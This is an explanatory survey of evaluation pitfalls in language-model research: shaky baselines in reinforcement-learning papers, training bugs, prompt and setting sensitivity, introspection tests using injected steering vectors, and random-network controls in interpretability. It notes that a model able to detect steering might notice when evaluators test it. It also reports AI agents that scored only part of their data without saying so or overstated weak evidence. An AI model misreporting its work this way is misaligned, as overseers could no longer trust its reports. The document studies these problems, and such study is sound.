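The best-known case is Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, had given its starting score as 49.4%, while Chandak and colleagues took 64.3% from a standardized evaluation. The choice between these two figures greatly changes the apparent gains:

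| Reward used in training | Score after training | Gain from 49.4% | Gain from 64.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 78.5% | +29.1 | +14.2 |
| Chosen wrong answers | 73.5% | +24.1 | +9.2 |
| Random | 70.8% | +21.4 | +6.5 |
| Any answer in the right format | 63.2% | +13.8 | −1.1 |

A reader of the audit objected that 49% was believable, since Qwen's own report gave only 55.4% for this model even with four worked examples in the prompt. Chandak and colleagues replied that the 55.4% was for the full MATH dataset, not MATH-500, on which other papers had also found about 64%.

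The reader's second objection was more serious. The last column of the table is the difference between scores obtained under different setups. A better setup might also add 15 points to the trained models, in which case the original gains would be right. Checking this would require running the untrained and trained models under the same setup. Chandak and colleagues agreed that this would be ideal, but said that, to their knowledge, the papers' trained models had not been released. Their main, narrower point was that if different settings alone can raise the score, a gain from training may not mean better reasoning. The reader came to think that the papers contained too little evidence for their conclusions, not that the conclusions were wrong.

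An appendix to *Spurious Rewards* helps with both disputes. Shao and colleagues tested the untrained model with five prompts and got scores from 49.4% to 68.8%, so both disputed figures are plausible for the same model. The highest score came from a prompt of Latin placeholder text. The researchers then repeated the training with each prompt. Three of the prompts had starting scores of 49.4%, 55.8% and 63.2%, but accuracy after training was similar for all three.

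A better prompt therefore helped the untrained model more than the trained one, which supports the suspicion that the low starting score had exaggerated the gains. This is not quite the test the reader asked for, because each model was also trained with its prompt, and nobody ran a single trained model under several prompts.

### Gains that depend on the model family

Even with a fair baseline, a gain on Qwen may not carry over to other model families. Shao and colleagues tested four Qwen models, four Llama models and two OLMo models. Training with wrong answers as the target improved the Qwen models, but the Llama and OLMo models mostly stayed level or got worse. The same pattern appeared with two methods published by other researchers, one that trains on a single example and one that uses the model's own most common answer as the target.

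Part of the explanation is that, before the training began, Qwen2.5-Math-7B already wrote Python code in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it had no way to run the code. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random or wrong rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more, and accuracy rose with it.

Shao and colleagues also tried to produce the habit directly by making models begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 49.4% to 64.4%, but it cut the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%. A researcher who developed this prompt on the Qwen model and reused it on the Llama model would have made the Llama model much less accurate.

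Random rewards should, on average, push a model in no particular direction, so it is odd that they can strengthen any habit. Shao and colleagues attribute this to clipping, a feature of their training algorithm that limits how much each update can change the model. They show mathematically that clipping leaves a small push towards whatever the model already tends to do. When they removed clipping, the models did not improve on average, though some runs got better or worse by chance.

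Other researchers disagree about how much this explains. Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, found that clipping makes a model's answers more confident, but that making a model more confident is not enough on its own to improve accuracy. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that random rewards left performance unchanged, as the theory predicts, when the training algorithm followed the average push more closely. The gain from random rewards therefore depends on the training algorithm as well as the model.

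Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, argue that the model family is the wrong thing to look at. In their view, such unusual training methods work when the model is already good at the task. They measure this by pass@k, the chance that at least one of k answers to a question is right. If a model writes n answers and c of them are right, then for that question

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

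where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. With one right answer out of four, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6, or one half.

They trained one Qwen and one Llama model with correct and with random rewards, and tested both on mathematics and logic. The table shows accuracy on three of the tests. "Operation" is a category of puzzles from a benchmark designed to require little outside knowledge, and BBH is a collection of multi-step reasoning tasks.

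| Model and test | Before training | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, BBH | 38.6% | 32.1% | 49.1% |

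Random rewards helped Llama on Operation and hurt Qwen on BBH, so their effect did not depend on the model alone. Correct rewards helped in all six cases. The same division appeared when Wu, Wang and colleagues trained on a single example. On MATH-500, Qwen reached 65.2%, close to its 71.0% with the full training set, while Llama fell slightly to 30.3%.

Another possible explanation is that Qwen had seen the test questions before. Wu, Wang and colleagues gave the models the first 60% of each question and checked whether they could complete it word for word. Qwen completed 21.2% of the MATH-500 questions and Llama 3.8%, but neither completed any Operation question. Since random rewards also helped on Operation, the effect does not require memorized questions, though they may add to it on MATH-500.

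Their rule has exceptions. Random rewards raised Qwen's accuracy from 1.5% to 10.2% on logic puzzles that they classed as unfamiliar to it. On another category, where Llama already scored 86.4%, random rewards added less than a percentage point. The rule also can't be applied using only the starting accuracy in the table, where Qwen does better on BBH than on Operation, because it depends on what the model can do in several attempts (pass@k). But researchers can measure pass@k before training, so they can predict whether a method will work on a new model instead of explaining the result afterwards.

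The starting scores in *Mirage or Method?* may also be too low. Its 40.8% for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 is close to the 41.6% in *Spurious Rewards*, where the model wrote code in 92% of its answers. Only 39.9% of the answers with code were right, compared with 61.5% of those without. The questions it answered without code may have been easier, but the difference suggests that discouraging code might raise the starting score considerably. The gains on MATH-500 from both correct and random rewards would then be smaller.

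### Software bugs that weakened a baseline

Sometimes a baseline does badly because of an unnoticed error. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two such errors behind a series of published gains. A reasoning model usually learns to imitate worked solutions first (supervised fine-tuning), then goes through reinforcement learning. Several papers had reported better results from mixed-policy methods, which combine the two stages.

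The more serious bug was in DeepSpeed, a software library for training large models. To save memory, such software splits a batch of examples into smaller pieces, calculates the changes to the model from each piece, and applies their sum. In one memory-saving mode, the update included only the changes from the first piece, so if a batch was split into eight pieces, the other seven had no effect on the model.

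The second bug was in how another program, OpenRLHF, averaged the training error. Suppose one piece has 100 tokens with an average error of 1 and another has 900 tokens with an average error of 2. The average over all tokens is 1.9, but the program would have averaged the two averages to get 1.5, giving the short piece too much influence.

Limozin and colleagues trained the supervised baseline for Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each bug present or fixed, three times per version. The scores are averages over five mathematics tests and one general test.

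| Version of the baseline | Average score |
|---|---|
| Both bugs present | 48.3 |
| Only the averaging fixed | 49.1 |
| Only the update fixed | 53.4 |
| Both fixed | 54.0 |
| Separate software without either bug | 53.8 |

The 5.7-point difference is far larger than the spread between reruns, which was at most 0.9 points. The agreement with separate software is good evidence that the repair was correct.

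The mixed-policy methods ran on software that did not use DeepSpeed, so the main bug affected only the baseline. Testing on new questions or repeating the comparison on Llama with the same software would not have exposed the bug, because it would have weakened the baseline's results in both cases. The agreement between papers was also less reassuring than it looked, because one of them, on a method called Prefix-RFT, had taken its baseline scores from an earlier paper that had the bugs.

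Another paper, on a method called SRFT, had a weak baseline because it trained the baseline with a tenth of the learning rate used in other papers. When Limozin and colleagues trained the baseline themselves, it scored 48.3 with the SRFT paper's settings and 53.8 with those from the other papers. The stronger baseline reduced SRFT's advantage from 7.6 points to 2.1.

The usual two-stage method, supervised training followed by reinforcement learning, averaged 57.0 on six mathematics tests once the supervised training was fixed. SRFT, the best of the five mixed-policy methods, had a reported average of 53.2. The two-stage method's lead was much larger on Llama-3.1-8B, at 43.7 to 21.5. SRFT still scored higher on three tests outside mathematics, at 62.5 to 59.9.

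These comparisons have some of the same problems as the audit of the seven papers. Limozin and colleagues retrained only two of the five competing methods, once each, and took the other scores from the original papers. One of the retrained methods, LUFFY, scored 46.3 in their run, but its inventors reported 50.1, so a difference in setup may change scores by several points. They also could not confirm which settings two of the papers used for the baseline. The bugs are well established and the published comparisons are unreliable, but mixed-policy training may still be useful, because they did not test whether it would add anything to a model that had first gone through proper supervised training.

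The bugs may also explain why earlier researchers gave Llama a simpler prompt than they gave Qwen. They reported that Llama could not follow the full prompt. After the repaired supervised training, Llama followed it without difficulty, so Limozin and colleagues used the same prompt for both families. They suspect that poor training caused the original problem, in which case the earlier researchers had adapted their prompt to a software error rather than a limitation of Llama.

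## Moving an evaluation to a new model

An evaluation's questions can stay the same while almost everything around them changes. An evaluator who ports a test to a new model has to decide:

- how to word the instructions, and whether to use the model's chat template, which marks off the user's text from the model's
- whether to include worked examples
- how to find the answer in the reply (a program that looks for "Answer: B" may miss "I would pick B")
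- how much randomness to allow in the choice of each token, which a setting called temperature controls
- how many tokens the model may write
- for agents, which tools to provide and which program, called a scaffold, to run the model in
- how to grade replies that a simple program can't score, often with a second language model

Even a multiple-choice test has no standard setup. Epoch AI, a research organization that runs benchmarks independently of AI developers, compared four programs for running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions with four options each. The wording of the instructions differs between programs, and the default temperatures range from 0 to 1. One program, OpenAI's simple-evals, also uses a one-sentence system prompt for some GPT models, a long one for two Claude models and none for reasoning models. An evaluator who uses this program adapts the test to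 each model, perhaps without noticing.

On GPQA-Diamond, the prompt and temperature seem to matter little for current reasoning models. Epoch AI ran OpenAI's gpt-oss with several prompts and temperatures, and its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, about as much as they vary across repeated runs of a single setup. Scores for agents can depend much more on the setup. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real software, changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%.

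The company that hosts an open model can also affect its score. When Epoch AI accessed gpt-oss through an intermediary, one host did not receive the requested reasoning level, so the model scored the same at all three levels. An evaluator who used only that host might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help.

### How much each setting moves a score

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) changed such settings one at a time on nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tests included MATH-500 and two much smaller sets from US mathematics competitions, AIME 2024 with 30 questions and AMC 2023 with 40. On a 30-question test, each question is worth 3.3 percentage points, so a reported gain of 3 points may come from a single extra correct answer.

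| What changed | How far scores moved |
|---|---|
| Random seed, 20 runs per model | Up to 15 points on AIME, 13 on AMC |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | Up to 15 points |
| Top-p, which excludes unlikely tokens, from 0 to 1 | Up to 8 points |
| Computer cluster | Up to 8 points on AIME for one model and 6 for another |
| Evaluation software | 0 points on AIME for one model and 4.5 for another |

Hochlehnert and colleagues say the standard deviation across seeds is 5 to 15 points. But no standard deviation in their final results is above 9 points, so the 15 may be the difference between the best and worst runs.

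Some of the other effects may also be partly noise. The 4.5-point difference between evaluation programs came from averages of only three runs, and the model's AIME scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points between runs, so chance could produce a gap of that size. Changing the cluster may have much the same effect as changing the seed, because a tiny rounding difference can change one token and therefore everything the model writes after it.

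The prompt and the output limit had more predictable effects. Models trained to follow instructions did best with their own chat template and a prompt written for mathematics. Some base models, which lack that training, may do better without a template. A low output limit cut off long solutions before the model reached an answer.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning the temperature and top-p separately for each model, keeping them fixed across tests, and averaging at least ten runs on small tests. Averaging more runs reduces the selection bias that tuning creates. For one 1.5-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, AIME scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If an evaluator tries 11 temperatures once each and reports the best score, this noise inflates the score by at most 10.5 points on average, according to the best-of-k bound. With ten runs at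 each temperature, the bound falls to 3.3 points, or one question.

With tuned settings and repeated runs, several published improvements disappeared. The developers of OpenRS had reported gains of 10% to 15% from reinforcement learning on several tests. In the new runs, three OpenRS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 28.7% for the model they started from. DeepScaleR, another model with the same starting point, reached 37.0% and also kept a clear lead on the next year's exam. (For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, these runs gave the same starting score on MATH-500 that the audit of reinforcement-learning baselines used.)

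Other gains did not carry over to new questions. LIMR scored 30.7% on AIME 2024, compared with 20.7% for its starting model, but on AIME 2025 it scored 7.8% and the starting model scored 8.7%. Tuning the temperature for each model makes a comparison fairer, but it can't correct for training or design choices that happened to suit one year's exam.

### The same prompt or the best prompt for each model

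Suppose an evaluator tests two models with two prompts and gets these invented scores:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 60% |
| Model B | 55% | 72% |

Model A leads by 15 points with the first prompt, and Model B leads by 12 with the second. If each model gets its better prompt, Model B leads by 2. If the evaluator knows Model A well and writes a third prompt that raises its score to 76%, Model A leads by 4, but only because the evaluator spent more effort on it.

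Testing models with the same prompt, like training them with the same recipe, shows how they compare without adaptation. Other researchers can repeat the test, and nobody can favour a model by working harder on its prompt. But if the prompt matches the format used in one model's training, another model may score lower because of formatting rather than ability.

The case for tuning is stronger when an evaluation is meant to measure the best a model can do. An attacker would probably try more than one prompt, so a low score with a standard prompt would be poor evidence that a model can't help with a cyberattack. But even after tuning, a low score may mean that the evaluator didn't try hard enough, and two honest evaluators can get different answers.

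Epoch AI uses consistent, documented settings across models for the benchmarks it runs itself. For agents, however, its newsletter writers think a standard scaffold is usually enough to compare models, but that measuring the frontier of AI ability requires leading products such as Claude Code. They warn that customizing the scaffold for each model risks fitting it to the test. Separating the two purposes is sensible, as long as nobody uses scores from the frontier tests to rank the underlying models.

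On simple tests, the choice may make little difference. Epoch AI compared its own GPQA scores with those that developers had reported for their top models and found no significant differences. But GPQA has so few questions that the comparison could miss a difference of a few points.

### A test of introspection on Claude and on open models

The same dilemma arises in a safety-relevant test of whether language models can notice changes to their own activations. A model with this ability might help people monitor its internal states, but it might also notice when evaluators steer it during a test. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, first ran the test on Anthropic's Claude models. It works as follows:

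1. Build a steering vector for a concept such as bread from the model's activations on "Tell me about bread", minus the average for other words.
2. Tell the model that a researcher can inject "thoughts" into its mind and will do so on half of the trials.
3. Add the vector to the residual stream at one layer, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what the thought is about.
4. Have Claude Sonnet 4 judge the reply. To succeed, the reply must be coherent, report an injection, name the right concept, and report the injection before mentioning the concept.

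Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at its best layer, about two thirds of the way through the model, and an injection strength of 2. The publicly released Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey used the best layer and strength for each model when comparing them, so even the original comparison involved retuning.

Lindsey used 50 words to compare layers. A rate of 20% on 50 trials has a standard error of about 6 points, so choosing the best layer may have raised the result somewhat. That choice can't explain the whole result, because a model that never detected an injection would score zero at every layer.

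Several groups have since moved the test to open models. Each chose new layers and strengths, and most also changed the scoring. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) injected a vector while Llama-3.1-8B read one sentence, then asked for a yes-or-no answer and compared the logits for "yes" and "no". Without an injection, the logit for "no" was 3.96 higher. After correcting for this bias, they measured 97.3% detection accuracy at layer 0 and strength 5.

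But the injection had made the model more likely to answer yes to any question. On the test question, it moved the logits towards "yes" by an average of 3.19, which would still leave "no" ahead. On unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, it moved them by 3.22. The two shifts were almost identical at all 40 combinations of layer and strength. In the original test, Lindsey checked Claude Opus 4.1 for this bias and found none.

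The same Llama model did better on a task that a general bias towards "yes" can't solve. At the best setting, it picked out which of ten sentences had received the injection 88% of the time, compared with 10% by chance. Hahami and colleagues tried 77 settings but made 500 predictions at each, so choosing the best one could account for only a few percentage points. The best result came from layer 2 of 32, much earlier than in Claude, so the two models may not be doing the same thing.

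### Why the success rates are hard to compare

Three other groups kept more of the original test. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang et al., 2026), which Lindsey co-authored, mainly used Gemma-3-27B. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) tested two much larger models. The table compares some of their results with those from the original test.

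| Model | Layer and strength | Scoring | Reported an injection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | About two thirds through, 2 | Claude Sonnet 4 | About 20%, naming the concept | 0 of 100 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | Layers 21–42 together, 20 | Probability of "yes" | 0.3% or 39.9%, depending on the prompt | 0.2% or 0.8% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Layer 37 of 62, 2 | A language model | 10.8% | 0% |
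| Qwen3-235B | 15 layers, 5 strengths | Claude 3 Haiku | 3.6% to 53.9%, depending on the layer | 0 of 30 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 8 layers, 4 strengths | Claude 3 Haiku | 4.3% to 31.7%, depending on the layer | 0 of 50 |

As with other steering methods, the strengths are not on a common scale across models, and these groups also built their vectors differently.

The success rates also measure different things. Lindsey required the model to name the concept and counted incoherent replies as failures. Lederman and Mahowald left incoherent replies out of the calculation. If 1,000 injections produced 50 coherent replies and 20 of those reported an injection, the rate would be 40% by their method but 2% of all trials. When success also required naming the right concept, the highest rates were 13.9% for Qwen and 12.9% for Llama. When Qwen named a specific wrong concept, it said "apple" about three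 quarters of the time.

For Llama, Lederman and Mahowald began with nine injection strengths and kept four, partly because detection peaked at 25% or more at those strengths. They used 821 words, so chance errors should be small, but dropping the strengths that worked badly still raises the reported average. They ran far fewer trials without an injection, and zero false alarms in 30 trials is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 10%.

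Training may hide the ability the test is meant to measure. Macar and colleagues suspected that learning to refuse requests also teaches a model to deny having thoughts. When they removed the direction associated with refusal from Gemma's activations, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. An evaluator who ran the test on Gemma without this change would get a much lower estimate of its ability.

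### A prompt that helps one model and hurts another

The prompt made the largest difference in the experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues. They injected a concept into an earlier part of the conversation and stopped the injection before asking the model about it. With a plain description of the experiment in the prompt, the injection raised the probability that the model would answer "yes" only from 0.2% to 0.3%. When they added a document that explained how a model might access its earlier states and included the abstract of Lindsey's paper, the injection raised the probability from 0.8% to 39.9%.

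The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B. These scores average the accuracy on trials with and without an injection, so guessing would give 50%:

| | Without the document | With the document |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 50.1% | 69.6% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 75.2% | 37.9% |

Llama leads by 25 points without the document, and Qwen leads by 32 with it. If each model gets its better prompt, Llama leads by about 6. A researcher who developed the document on Qwen and reused it on Llama would have reported that the effect failed to transfer.

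Macar and colleagues found less sensitivity to the prompt. Three of their seven prompts, including one that told the model injections were rare, produced moderate detection and no false alarms in both Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-235B. But asking for the answer in a rigid format suppressed detection only in Gemma. Asking whether the model noticed anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, led to more false alarms and less detection in both models.

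Two groups reached opposite conclusions about Qwen2.5-72B. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, found that it almost never reported an injection. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues measured an accuracy of 55% without an added document, but between 79% and 94% with any of the five documents they tried, one of which was meaningless filler text. The two groups also used different methods to inject the vectors and read the answers, so the prompt may not explain the whole disagreement.

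Singh and colleagues searched for the best layer and strength for each model, then tested those settings on new samples. They also tried two prompts and featured the one that reproduced Lindsey's pattern. With these choices, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B often reported real injections and rarely gave false alarms.

Singh and colleagues then added trials with no injection, using a prompt that described the model as obsessed with a concept. Both models often called this an injection too. Even with "the prompt was manipulated" as a third answer, the models couldn't reliably tell a manipulated prompt from an injection. This was true of every prompt that had reproduced the original pattern.

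Singh and colleagues conclude that the models may be reacting to anything unusual instead of monitoring their activations. This conclusion is more convincing because the tuning had given the models their best chance on the original test. The result may not apply to Claude. In a separate experiment, Lindsey found that Claude models could repeat a sentence correctly while naming a concept injected over it, so they could distinguish at least some injected concepts from text. Singh and colleagues could not run their new condition on Lindsey's model, because it is not accessible outside Anthropic.

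## Negative controls and independent reruns

Success on a new model means little if the same procedure would also succeed where there is nothing to find. Researchers can check this with a negative control, a case where a sound method should find nothing. In interpretability, the usual control is an untrained network with random weights.

Suppose a researcher thinks a new model is equally likely to have or lack some mechanism, and her procedure reports the mechanism in 95% of the models that have it. If it also reports the mechanism in 10% of the models that lack it, a positive result raises the probability from 50% to 90%. If this false positive rate is 80%, a positive result raises the probability only to 54%. Giving her more settings to adjust tends to raise both the detection rate and the false positive rate, but a paper that covers only real models provides no estimate of the false positive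 rate.

### The dead salmon

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotional content, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that interpretability methods produce similar false discoveries.

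In one experiment, 300 sentences from film reviews were run through a version of BERT, an early language model from Google, with random weights. A probe, which is a simple classifier that learns to read some property from a network's activations, predicted whether a sentence was positive or negative better than chance, even on sentences held out from its training. This is probably because a random network still gives each word a consistent effect on the activations, so the probe can detect a word like "awful".

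The remedy they propose is to compare the trained network with B copies that have the same architecture but random weights:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

They tried this with B = 20 on three probing tasks. For sentiment in BERT, every layer of the trained model beat random guessing by a wide margin, but no layer was distinguishable from the random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers passed this test. For the coordinates of places in Pythia-160M, the final layers passed.

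Comparing the trained network with only twenty random ones is a weak test, however. The smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, and a single random network that does as well as the trained one raises it to 0.095. The sentiment test may therefore have missed a real difference, especially since the trained model's advantage grew in the later layers. The positive results are also fragile, because correcting for tests on just two layers would raise even the smallest p-value above 0.05.

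The researcher also has to choose what to randomize. In the test on places, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues kept the trained token embeddings and randomized only the layers above them. The embeddings already held some information about location, so a fully random network would have been easier to beat.

### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same kind of control to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random weights. In a further control, they gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so even the token's identity was lost.

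An automatic test scored the features' labels. A language model received a feature's label and texts with certain tokens marked, and predicted from the label whether those tokens activated the feature. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control with changing vectors stayed near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and earlier research on one-layer transformers also found a clear difference. A researcher who runs the control only on a small model could wrongly assume that the score also separates learned from unlearned features in a larger one.

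Another measure did separate the trained models from the random ones. Heap and colleagues used entropy to measure how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. A feature that responds to one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has 3 bits. Entropy rose from layer to layer in trained models but stayed low in random ones. The control with changing vectors also had high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a sign of abstract features.

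One reply to such results is that a random network isn't empty. Suppose an input x is a mixture of a few active features, x = Dz, where z lists how active each feature is and D holds their directions. Multiplying by random weights W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The same few features are still active and only their directions have changed. Language already has this sparse structure, so an autoencoder trained on a random transformer may correctly describe something that came from the text. Heap and colleagues raise this possibility, and also found signs that random layers can make unstructured inputs look more sparse. Their control therefore shows that a high score is poor evidence that the model learned the features in training, but not that the features are imaginary.

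Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, avoid this objection by keeping the trained language model and randomizing part of the autoencoder instead. An autoencoder normally learns both when each feature is active and which direction it stands for. They fixed one or the other at random values, or allowed the directions to move only a limited distance from a random start. They compare the results with fully trained autoencoders as follows:

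| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variation in activations reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Automatic interpretability score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Identifying concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted edits to the model's answers | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The limit on movement is looser than it sounds. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its random start, but it could still reach 0.6 with any direction at right angles to that start. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma-2-2B, the main model tested, typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Good scores from this control may therefore reflect substantial learning. The controls that fix one part completely are stricter, though the other part is still trained.

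Korznikov and colleagues also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose features they knew. They mixed 3,200 features, some much more common than others, into lists of 100 numbers. All four types of autoencoder reproduced about 71% of the variation, so they looked equally good by that measure. But three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, mainly the most common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

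### Alignment maps that fit almost any algorithm

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that a test of whether a network carries out a particular algorithm is easy to pass if the researcher can use a flexible enough alignment map. This holds even though the researcher has to change the network's activations and predict what happens, which seems more demanding.

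Their algorithm for IOI has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. In the example with Mary and John, John gives the drink, so the order is ABBA and the answer is the first name. If Mary gave it instead, the order would be ABAB and the answer would be the second name. An alignment map, φ, is a reversible function that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, some of which stand for this variable. The test works as follows:

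1. Run the network on an ABBA sentence and an ABAB sentence, and apply φ to the activations of both at the chosen layer.
2. In the ABBA list, replace the numbers that stand for the variable with those from the ABAB list.
3. Turn the edited list back into activations with φ⁻¹ and let the network finish.
4. Check whether it now answers with the second name, as the algorithm would.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of these swaps on held-out examples after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Researchers train φ to make the outputs match, without changing the network's weights.

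Sutter and colleagues prove that a perfect map exists between a network and any algorithm for its task if five assumptions hold:

- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to give each step of the algorithm its own.
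- The network already solves the task.

The second and third assumptions allow the map to work like a lookup table. The activations identify each input exactly, so the map can recover both sentences, compute the algorithm's answer and produce activations that make the rest of the network give that answer. Such a map is almost no evidence of how the network normally works. The proof doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples, and Sutter and colleagues describe it as an extreme form of overfitting.

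Their experiments show that learning such a map is often possible even when the fifth assumption fails. With a flexible map, Pythia models with random weights reached 100% accuracy on IOI. On a simpler task about whether pairs of items are equal, a small network with random weights reached over 80% in the best of five runs.

Restricting the map, for example to a linear one that can only rotate or reflect the activations, makes the test harder to pass. In Pythia-410M, the linear map's accuracy on IOI roughly followed the model's own progress and came close to 100% only after full training, while an eight-layer map was nearly perfect from the start. But a linear map is the right choice only if the network stores the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that networks sometimes don't. Even the linear map sometimes did better than the model, so it may have learned part of the task.

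The choice of map can also change where a variable appears to be. On the equality task, linear maps did much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which suggests that the information had become harder to reach. This difference disappeared with flexible maps. If a researcher gets a poor match on a new model with a linear map and then switches to an eight-layer map, the switch alone could produce a perfect score.

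Ordinary held-out data may not reveal the problem, because the flexible maps also worked on new examples. They failed when the test sentences used names absent from training. Testing on new names therefore catches some of this fitting, and the researcher doesn't have to assume that the network is linear.

### Many explanations for one small network

A method that beats every random network has probably found something the model learned, but its explanation may still be one of many that fit. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) examined this in a network small enough to search exhaustively, with two hidden layers of three neurons each. The network computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

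Different algorithms can compute XOR using different intermediate steps. One checks that at least one input is true and that the inputs aren't both true. Another checks for "A but not B" and for "B but not A", and answers yes if either holds.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues first looked for circuits and then interpreted their neurons as logical operations. They found 85 circuits that performed the task perfectly on their own, and each had about 536 valid interpretations on average. They then started with two candidate algorithms and looked for each one in the network. Both fitted, and together they had 159 perfect mappings.

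Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number among networks with at least one valid explanation rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started with algorithms. Training a network on several logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, but the number stopped falling at about four operations.

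XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so an explanation can easily fit them all. A language task with thousands of varied prompts should rule out many more explanations. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone.

If many explanations fit every model, a researcher who looks for the first model's algorithm in a second model will probably find it, even if another algorithm fits equally well. Two researchers who study identical models may also report different mechanisms, much as circuit-discovery software can return different circuits for one model. Neither result would show whether the models work alike. This matters for a claim that two models share one mechanism, though Méloux, Portet and colleagues accept that it may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model's behaviour.

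### MechEvalAgent

Somebody has to rerun a study to find out that its code doesn't run or that its researchers scored only some of their examples, because controls with random networks can't show either problem. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an AI system built to do this for interpretability research.

MechEvalAgent runs a project's code and checks whether its conclusions match its results. A separate session then tries to reproduce the results from the plan and code without seeing the original report. MechEvalAgent also tests the findings on a new model or new inputs. Bai and colleagues applied it to 30 projects. AI agents had produced 20 of these, of which ten replicated known studies and ten answered open questions. The other ten were published projects by human researchers.

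| Type of problem | Projects with at least one failure |
|---|---|
| Reproducibility | 28 of 30 |
| Coherence between plan, results and conclusions | 24 of 30 |
| Generalization | 3 of 30 |

The first figure doesn't mean that 28 results were false, because a project could fail the 11-item reproducibility checklist for code that crashed or repeated an earlier step. Each item also had to pass in all three runs of the evaluation. On average, projects failed 60% of the code-quality checks but only 13.3% of the checks on whether the results could be reproduced.

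Some of the failures were serious. In an AI agent's project on how GPT-2 predicts acronyms, the code calculated a score from only the first 20 examples, with no note that it had done so. The score was 0.66 on those examples and 0.72 on the full set. Another AI agent concluded that its evidence strongly supported the known IOI circuit, although its own circuit retained −4.2% of the model's performance. A published project on removing concepts from language models lacked the code for two of its reported experiments.

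Human reviewers using the same checklist as MechEvalAgent found 87 failures. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and another 51 that the reviewers did not report. A version that read only the written report agreed with the reviewers on 84.7% of the coherence checks but on 26.4% of the reproducibility checks, where the full system agreed on 80.6%. This is good evidence that running the code matters. The evidence that the 51 extra failures are real is weaker, because the reviewers were three of the paper's authors and only one of them assessed each project.

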